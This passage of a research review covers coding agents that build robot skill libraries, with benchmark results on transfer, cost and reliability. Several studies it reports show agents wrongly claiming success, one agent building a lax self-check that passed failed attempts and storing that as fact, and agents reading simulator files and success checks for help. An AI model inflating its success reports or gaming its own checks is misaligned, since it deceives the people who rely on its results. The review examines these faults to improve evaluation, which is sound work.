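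The paper reports no PiPER trials without the memories, so we can't tell how much they helped there. In simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 78.5% of trials on ten tasks with the full memories and 68.0% with only the instruction. Memories written from the demonstration alone, without practice, reached 69.0%, so almost all of the benefit depended on practice.

*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) carries a practice environment from one robot to others. From one real demonstration, the system builds a simulated copy of the scene and a test for success. Other robots receive both, along with the first robot's task plan and notes on physical difficulties, and then develop their own programs in the simulation. A robot with similar arms copied 95% of the first robot's skill functions unchanged, while robots with different arms and hands wrote their own. The code therefore transferred only between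 similar bodies, but the test worked for all the robots, because whether two cups are stacked doesn't depend on which robot stacked them. The final programs succeeded in 80% of 280 real trials on four robots.

A robot that receives a transferred library may also need further practice. In *EvoTER* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a real robot needed fewer attempts to learn short skills when it started with skills learned in simulation. Longer tasks still required practice on the real robot, which raised the success rate from 20% to between 80% and 100%, depending on the task.

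### New scenes and other tasks

A robot can also keep its body and language model but face a new arrangement of objects. *EmbodiedEvo* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much practice helps in this case, using 42 simulated tasks. An agent practised each task in one scene, where it could start over and run up to 100 programs. It saved code for useful operations and written lessons about when to use them. The researchers then froze the code and lessons and gave them to new agents, which had one continuous attempt in each of five other scenes.

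With GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 8.50% without experience to 30.17% with it. Astra went from never completing a game of noughts and crosses to completing it in all five scenes. Without experience, its gripper reached the right position but picked up nothing, and in one attempt it used a third of its permitted actions before it held a ring. With experience, it called a stored routine for pinching the ring's rim. In a sorting task, Astra had started to move before a demonstration was over. After using a stored lesson about watching to the end, it reproduced the demonstrated order, which differed from the one in practice. But it never inserted a key, with or without experience, because it dropped the key while passing it between hands.

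With the saved code and lessons, the average cost of an attempt rose by 41%, from $4.06 to $5.73, because the agent had more to read and ran more programs. The cost per success still fell from about $48 to $19, not counting the cost of practice, because more attempts succeeded. Giving the agent a full record of the practice instead produced nearly the same success rate, 29.78%, but cost $12.20 per attempt.

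On 12 of the tasks, the researchers also supplied experience from a different task. Success rose by 21.4 points with experience from the same task, 14.7 points with experience from a related task and 16.7 points with experience from an unrelated one. With about 60 attempts per condition, the difference between related and unrelated tasks is too small to be meaningful. But the gain from unrelated experience suggests that much of the benefit came from general habits, such as moving in small steps and checking that the gripper still holds the object. The effects also varied widely between tasks. On one task, unrelated experience raised success by 100 points and related experience had no effect, while on another, related experience raised it by 40 points and unrelated experience had no effect.

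RoboSkill's packages of text and code can save an agent time on another task even when they don't raise its success rate. Xie and colleagues gave agents a package from a different household task and none from the task itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt success rate rose from 30% to 44%, and its average time fell from 86 to 66 minutes. Claude Opus 5's success rate dropped slightly, from 60% to 56%, but its average time fell from 77 to 44 minutes.

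### Experience from a stronger model

EmbodiedEvo's saved experience is ordinary code and text, so another model can read it. Li and colleagues tested three weaker agents with no experience, with their own, and with experience from Astra at a high reasoning setting:

| Agent | No experience | Its own experience | Astra's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning | 4.3% | 8.7% | 23.1% |
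| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.2% | 2.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.5% |

Sol and Luna gained nothing from their own practice but could use what Astra had learned. In one task, the robot had to cover blocks with cups. Using its own procedure, Sol lost a cup while moving it sideways. It finished the task with Astra's notes, which gave one grasp height for an empty cup and another for a cup with a block under it.

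The same happened on a real robot in RoboSkill's tests, where Sol succeeded in 13% of 30 trials on six easy tasks by itself and in 70% with Astra's packages. But the weakest model, Luna, gained only 5.5 points in EmbodiedEvo, which fits the finding in *SEAR* (2026) that an inherited library helps most when a model does moderately well without it.

### Do strong models still need a library?

*Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) addresses this question with a library of 250 skills. Of these, 133 perform actions, many by calling a VLA. Another 20 interpret images, and 97 are written guidance on planning, checking and recovery. The 100 simulated test tasks come from 25 LIBERO-PRO tasks, each with four kinds of change.

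The benchmark has three modes. In native control, the agent has no skills and uses basic commands to move the arm, operate the gripper and measure distances. In skill-only execution, it can act only through a few skills selected for the task. In Agent-Directed Reuse, it has both the native controls and the skills, and may use, edit or ignore each skill. Sol selected the skills, and the other agents received the same selection.

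| Model | Success, native control | Success, skills only | Tokens per task, native control | Tokens per task, skills only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11% | 63% | 5.4 million | 0.8 million |
| Kimi K3 | 43% | 62% | 2.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 64% | 2.8 million | 0.7 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 61% | 2.3 million | 0.6 million |

With skills only, four very different models scored within three points of one another, which suggests that the selected skills limited performance more than the models did. Sol scored far higher with skills only than it did alone, while Astra scored far lower.

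The researchers then let Astra choose when to use a skill. In a further test, they gave it a single skill built on Jev, a separate decision model. Astra planned short movements, and Jev chose the directions and gripper actions to carry them out. The last column divides the average tokens per task by the success rate:

| What Astra could use | Success | Tokens per task | Minutes per task | Tokens per success |
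|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native control | 92% | 2.30 million | 20.5 | 2.5 million |
| Selected skills only | 61% | 0.56 million | 3.4 | 0.9 million |
| Both, by its own choice | 85% | 1.98 million | 18.1 | 2.3 million |
| The Jev skill | 81% | 1.14 million | 8.7 | 1.4 million |

Free choice recovered most of the lost success and used 14% fewer tokens and 12% less time than native control. Per success, it used only about 7% fewer tokens. The Jev skill saved much more, but its success rate was 11 points lower. Each task was run only once, so chance could explain part of the seven-point gap in success between free choice and native control.

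In one task, Astra had to pick up the bowl next to a small dish, with a similar bowl nearby. When Astra had only skills, the VLA repeatedly put the wrong bowl on the plate. Astra recognised the mistake and reworded its request several times, but it had no other way to grasp the right bowl. When it could choose between skills and native controls, it tried the VLA twice, then switched to native controls and finished in 5.8 minutes. Using native controls from the start took 34 minutes.

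*Embodied Skill Bench* concludes that as agents get stronger, skills add less to what the agents can do and mainly reduce cost. Sol's results fit the first part of this conclusion and Astra's fit the second, but the experiment has two weaknesses as a test of it.

Skill-only execution replaces the native controls instead of adding to them, so Astra's fall to 61% reflects the loss of those controls as well as the effect of the skills. The researchers let only Astra choose freely between skills and native controls, so it is unclear whether Sol would have done better with both. Sol's success ranged from 36% to 77% across five selections of skills. The best was a fixed set of ten that included skills for moving and turning the gripper directly, but it used 2.1 million tokens per task instead of 0.8 million. Much of the reduction in tokens seems to come from giving up fine control, which also limited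 success.

Second, the skills were mostly existing VLAs, control functions and advice, not lessons the agent had learned from its own failures. Such lessons helped even Astra complete more tasks in EmbodiedEvo, where it failed at most tasks without them, but they made each attempt more expensive. In the ASPIRE runs, Astra already succeeded in most trials with an empty library, and carrying the library over mainly cut the cost. The benefit of a library therefore seems to depend on how hard the tasks are for the model, and even a strong model can need one for tasks it can't yet do.

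The distinction also depends on whether the robot can try again. In RoboSkill's simulated tasks, the agent could reset the scene and start over for up to four hours. Astra eventually completed every task with or without stored skills, but access to up to three packages raised its first-attempt success from 72.5% to 97.5%. That improvement saves a few resets in a simulator, but it determines whether a robot can do the job at all in a kitchen where the first attempt may break a glass.

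## Measuring reliability and library growth

An 80% success rate can describe very different results. In one paper, a frozen program may have succeeded in 400 of 500 trials, from starting positions that nobody used during development. In another, an agent may have had ten attempts at one task, been given exact object positions, and been allowed to revise its program between attempts. The percentage also doesn't show whether the failures all occurred on the same few tasks, what resources the attempts used, or whether the stored skills contributed to the result.

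### Eight successes in ten trials

Trials on real robots are slow, so many papers report only ten per task. With the coding agent in *HexaShell*, a two-armed robot pushed a T-shaped block onto an outline, a task called PushT, in 8 of 10 trials. But a robot with a true success rate of 60% would do at least this well about one time in six.

A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

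( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 8 successes in 10 trials, this is (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or about 49% to 94%. Eighty successes in 100 trials give 71% to 87%, and even ten out of ten gives only 72% to 100%. LEAGUE's real robot also stacked cubes in 8 of 10 trials, and a more cautious method gives a slightly wider range for that result, 44% to 97%. HexaShell's robot took a papaya out of a plate in 5 of 10 trials, which gives 24% to 76%. That range overlaps too much with the one for PushT to show which task is harder for the robot.

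The interval covers only the chance variation between repeated trials of one program. If the agent started learning from scratch, it might write a much better or worse program, and more trials of the first program would not reveal this. Researchers have to repeat the whole learning process and report every run. Reporting only the best of several runs, as in the tests of AMP1, overstates what a typical run would achieve.

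Running the agent with and without the library from the same starting states is a more informative way to test whether the library helps. In 1,500 such pairs, HexaShell's skills turned 466 failures into successes and 72 successes into failures. If the skills made no difference, these 538 changes should split about evenly, so chance is very unlikely to explain the imbalance. As with PRACTICE's skill cards, the net gain, 26 percentage points in this case, does not show that some episodes got worse.

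### What each measure can miss

Papers on skill libraries use several measures besides the success rate:

| Measure | Meaning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | Share of a task's stages completed, or the rewards from all stages | Whether the robot ever finishes |
| Forward transfer | Success on new tasks that build on earlier ones | Whether extra practice, not the stored skills, explains the success |
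| Backward transfer | Success on earlier tasks after later learning | Whether the robot ever did those tasks well |
| Reuse rate | Share of later programs that call a stored skill | Whether the skill helped |
| Cost per solved task | Total spending divided by the number of successes | Tasks the robot never solves, and often the cost of practice |
| Library size | Number of stored skills | Whether the skills work, differ from one another or get used |

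Papers also calculate transfer in different ways. LRLL reports plain success rates, while Sleeping Robots reports the change from earlier performance, so their scores can't be compared directly.

A count of accepted skills measures activity, not progress, as the 123-round study showed.

### Solving a task once or every time

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model's code and manages what it reads. Each combination attempted each of 25 simulated tasks three times, starting from the same scene on all three attempts. The agents controlled a two-armed robot using colour images, without a depth camera, exact object positions or ready-made skills. A hidden program judged every attempt, and the agents never saw its verdicts.

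The table shows five of the nine combinations. The last column divides the cost of all 75 attempts by the number of successes:

| Agent | Success | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times | Subgoals completed | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 73.3% | 22 | 15 | 76.0% | $4.60 |
| Claude Opus 5, shared harness | 49.3% | 19 | 7 | 60.6% | $8.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 45.3% | 14 | 9 | 55.8% | $11.18 |
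| Gemini 3.6 Flash, shared harness | 20.0% | 8 | 3 | 24.1% | $3.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shared harness | 2.7% | 2 | 0 | 8.8% | $71.92 |

If Astra had a 73.3% chance of solving every task, it would solve about 98% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 39% all three times. It actually solved 88% at least once and 60% all three times, so it is dependable on some tasks and fails repeatedly on others. Opus 5 solved more tasks at least once with the shared harness but more tasks all three times with Claude Code, so the better harness depends on the purpose.

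Gemini had the lowest cost per success but never solved 17 of the 25 tasks. An agent can do well on this measure because its failed attempts cost little, so the cost needs to appear next to the success rate. The subgoal column can overstate progress because Lyu and colleagues credit a subgoal the first time the robot reaches it, even if the robot then undoes it, for instance by dropping an object it had lifted.

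The hidden judge also made it possible to check the agents' own reports of success. Three of Astra's 57 reports were wrong, compared with 13 of Opus 5's 49 with the shared harness and 11 of its 41 with Claude Code. If a library accepted every program its agent reported as successful, about one in four of Opus 5's entries would come from a failed attempt.

### Learning or trying more often

An agent's success rate can rise during practice even if nothing it stores is useful. *SEAR* lists five ways this can happen and pairs each with a control:

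| What can look like learning | Control |
|---|---|
| More attempts | Compare one long session with the best of three sessions a third as long, and compare runs with and without a library |
| Familiar tasks | Test on starting states the agent never saw, and at increasing distance from what it practised |
| Privileged information | Have a sealed judge run the final program |
| A larger budget | Give every method the same development time |
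| Luck | Repeat the whole run three times, including the building of the library |

The researchers applied these controls to 330 simulated tasks. The agent worked in one isolated software environment and submitted its finished program. In another environment, the judge ran the program from ten hidden starting states and ignored any success the program reported.

The first control divides an agent's gain over repeated short attempts into two parts:

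total gain = (one long session − best of three short ones) + (long session with library − long session without)

RoboLab, a set of 105 cluttered tabletop tasks, was the hardest of the five groups. Here a long session lasted two hours and a short one 40 minutes:

| Model | Best of three short sessions | One long session | One long session with its own library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
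| Kimi K3 | 6.4% | 30.1% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.1% | 18.3% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.5% | 46.9% | 42.4% |

Kimi K3 gained 45.5 points in total, but more than half of that came from having a longer session. In runs with at least one success, the first took a median of 88 minutes, so most short sessions ended too early. GPT-5.6 Sol needed only 21 minutes, and its score did not drop when the researchers split its time into shorter sessions.

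Sol's own library lowered its success rate from 46.9% to 42.4%. A library written by Opus 5 raised the rate to 60.6%, and one written by Kimi K3 raised it to 55.7%. Sol had stored mostly methods for locating objects and few checks on its grasps, and it kept adjusting old thresholds after they had failed in a new scene. The researchers used only one library from each of the other two models, so another library from the same model might help more or less. Still, testing Sol only with its own library would have suggested that it can't benefit from one.

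Some apparent gains from a library would also have occurred if the task had been rerun without one. In 276 combinations of a model and a task, two runs without a library had scored zero. A run with a library then had at least one success in 32.5% of these cases, but a third run without a library did so in 22.5%. About two-thirds of the apparent gains therefore needed only another try. The library itself added about 10 percentage points, whereas a comparison with only the two failed runs would have suggested a gain of 32.5.

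In one part of the study, agents had to practise without instructions or a judge. One Opus 5 agent used 16 episodes to build its own test for whether an object was in the right place. Only three of those episodes were failures, and in all three nothing had moved. Later, 699 attempts passed the test, but 91% of them had failed. The agent stopped as soon as the test passed, so 637 attempts ended without another try at the grasp. The agent then saved the test's result as a fact, and its later sessions relied on it. That run finished with 4.6% success, while two others with the same set-up reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

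Even the sealed judge didn't keep out all privileged information. Opus 5 read the simulator's scene files in 1,533 of 1,743 RoboLab runs, although a real robot has no such files, and 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's RoboLab programs used the simulator's success check to decide when to stop or what to do next. The rules permitted both. The researchers also found the exact text of a supposedly hidden instruction in one of the libraries they had planned to use for practice without instructions.

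### How far the skills carry

A single average can hide the condition that makes a library fail. Opus 5's LIBERO programs averaged 66.0% success under hidden hardware faults. They succeeded about 90% of the time under the seven faults that left the scene camera alone, but only 9% under the three that changed its position, angle or field of view, because the programs relied on those settings staying the same. A VLA that the agent had trained on successful runs of its programs scored about the same as the programs without faults (94.0% versus 94.4%), but scored 69% with the altered camera.

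The VLA did worse on RoboLab, scoring 47.2% to the programs' 68.0%, because the slow simulator produced too few successful runs to train it on. Someone choosing between the two would need to know whether the camera is likely to move.

*SEAR* also measures forward transfer to conditions increasingly different from those in practice. Opus 5's programs succeeded in 87.8% of trials on practised tasks, 59.7% when the scene or hardware changed, 33.3% on new tasks in the same simulator, and 28.7% in a different simulator. Part of the decline comes from harder tasks. The different simulator was RoboLab's, where Opus 5 reached only 61.9% even when it practised each task directly.

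The libraries for RoboLab grew to between 306 and 322 skills, but the median finished program used five. The skills that agents reused in a new simulator were mostly general routines for grasping and moving. Later programs imported one routine, for pinching a bowl's rim, 66 times. A larger library may therefore contain many skills that each solve a single task and only a few that are useful for the next task.

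### Exact positions and second chances

Many skill libraries grow in simulators where the agent can start over, but a robot in use may get only one attempt. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for coding agents without a skill library. The exam has 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots. Of 391 harder tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% with the full simulator state and 30% with only the robot's sensors.

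The settings differ in more than what the agent can observe. With the full state, Astra could also reset the scene as often as it liked, while most sensor-only tasks allowed no resets. In further runs, the researchers therefore added exact positions and resets separately:

| What Astra could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
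| Sensors, exact state and resets | 68% |
| The full privileged setting | 77% |

Resets helped Astra more than exact positions did. In two-thirds of its successes with resets, Astra had returned to a saved point partway through the task, so it could repeat a difficult stage without redoing the earlier ones.

The difference was greatest for precise work. Across eight agents, the failure rate for assembling parts rose from 34% in the privileged setting to 80% with sensors only, while the rate for placing objects rose from 23% to 35%. Exact positions barely helped at precise stages. Of 91 failures at such stages, Astra solved 21% when it had exact positions, 36% when it had resets, and 19% when it ran the task again with neither. The 19% is also a reason to treat the main scores with caution, because each agent had only one attempt per test.

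The harness, the software that runs the model, also affected the scores. On all 456 hard tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% in Codex and 22% in Claude Code, so a result for the model means little unless the harness is named. The scores don't represent robot tasks in general, because Wang and colleagues left out tasks that they considered easy or that a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved.

### From simulated success to a real robot

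*Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng et al., 2026) tested whether a program that works in a simulation of a real scene also works in the scene itself. An agent builds the simulation from a video of the workspace, using the robot's known dimensions to get the scale right. A coding agent then develops a program in that simulation, first with exact object positions, then with camera images and randomised conditions. In tests on real robots, the overall success rate was 80% of the rate in simulation.

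This is evidence that simulated success is useful, but the ratio doesn't show how high either rate was. A system that succeeds at 50% of its tasks in simulation and 40% on the robot has the same ratio as one that succeeds at 100% and then 80%. The real trials also tested the program together with an agent, which could use new observations to retry or recover during each trial. Researchers would have to run some of the programs that failed in simulation on the robot to find out how many would have worked there.

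Practice on a real robot can be just as misleading. In *SEAR*'s physical tests, practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row, which six runs achieved. A person then set up ten new scenes for each task. Only one of the six programs succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in four. The agents had reset their own scenes during practice and rarely created difficult ones. For example, only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice attempts at PushT required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

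*PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports success rates of 92% to 100% on seven real tasks. These rates combine attempts by successive versions of each program, so they measure success over the course of development rather than the reliability of any one version. They also don't reflect the time to a first success, which ranged from an hour and a half to 45 hours.

Scores also depend on whether the model stays in control during the task. On SEAR's five physical tasks, Astra's frozen programs scored 41% on average, but Astra scored 88% when it chose each movement itself. Episodes took a median of 12.8 minutes with a model in control and 3.8 minutes with a frozen program. The live tests used only five scenes per task, but the gap is large enough that a paper should specify whether it tested a frozen program or a model in control.

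### What a paper on a growing library should report

Jena and colleagues, whose survey proposes metrics for cumulative improvement, distinguish memory from two other ways an agent can make progress. These are feedback, where the agent runs a program and revises it within the same task, and search, where it runs several candidate programs and selects among them. Only memory makes a library grow in value, so an experiment measuring library growth has to hold feedback and search constant.

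Li and colleagues name five quantities that papers rarely state: cost, variance, whether the agent can see the judge, how often the judge is wrong, and how simulated results relate to real ones. Together with the problems found in the studies above, their list suggests that a paper should report:

- success with the system's own library and with an empty one, given the same time and number of attempts, and ideally with a library from another model
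- the number of trials per program, and the results of every repeat of the whole learning process
- results on new tasks and on all earlier ones as the library grows, including the tasks that got worse
- what the robot could observe, whether it could reset the scene, and what the agent could learn about the judge
- the judge's rates of false successes and false failures, based on a sample that people have checked
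- how many skills the system added, removed and actually used over time
- the cost of practice and the cost of later use, with failed attempts and human help included
- for claims about real robots, results for the same frozen programs in simulation and on the robot, including some that failed in simulation
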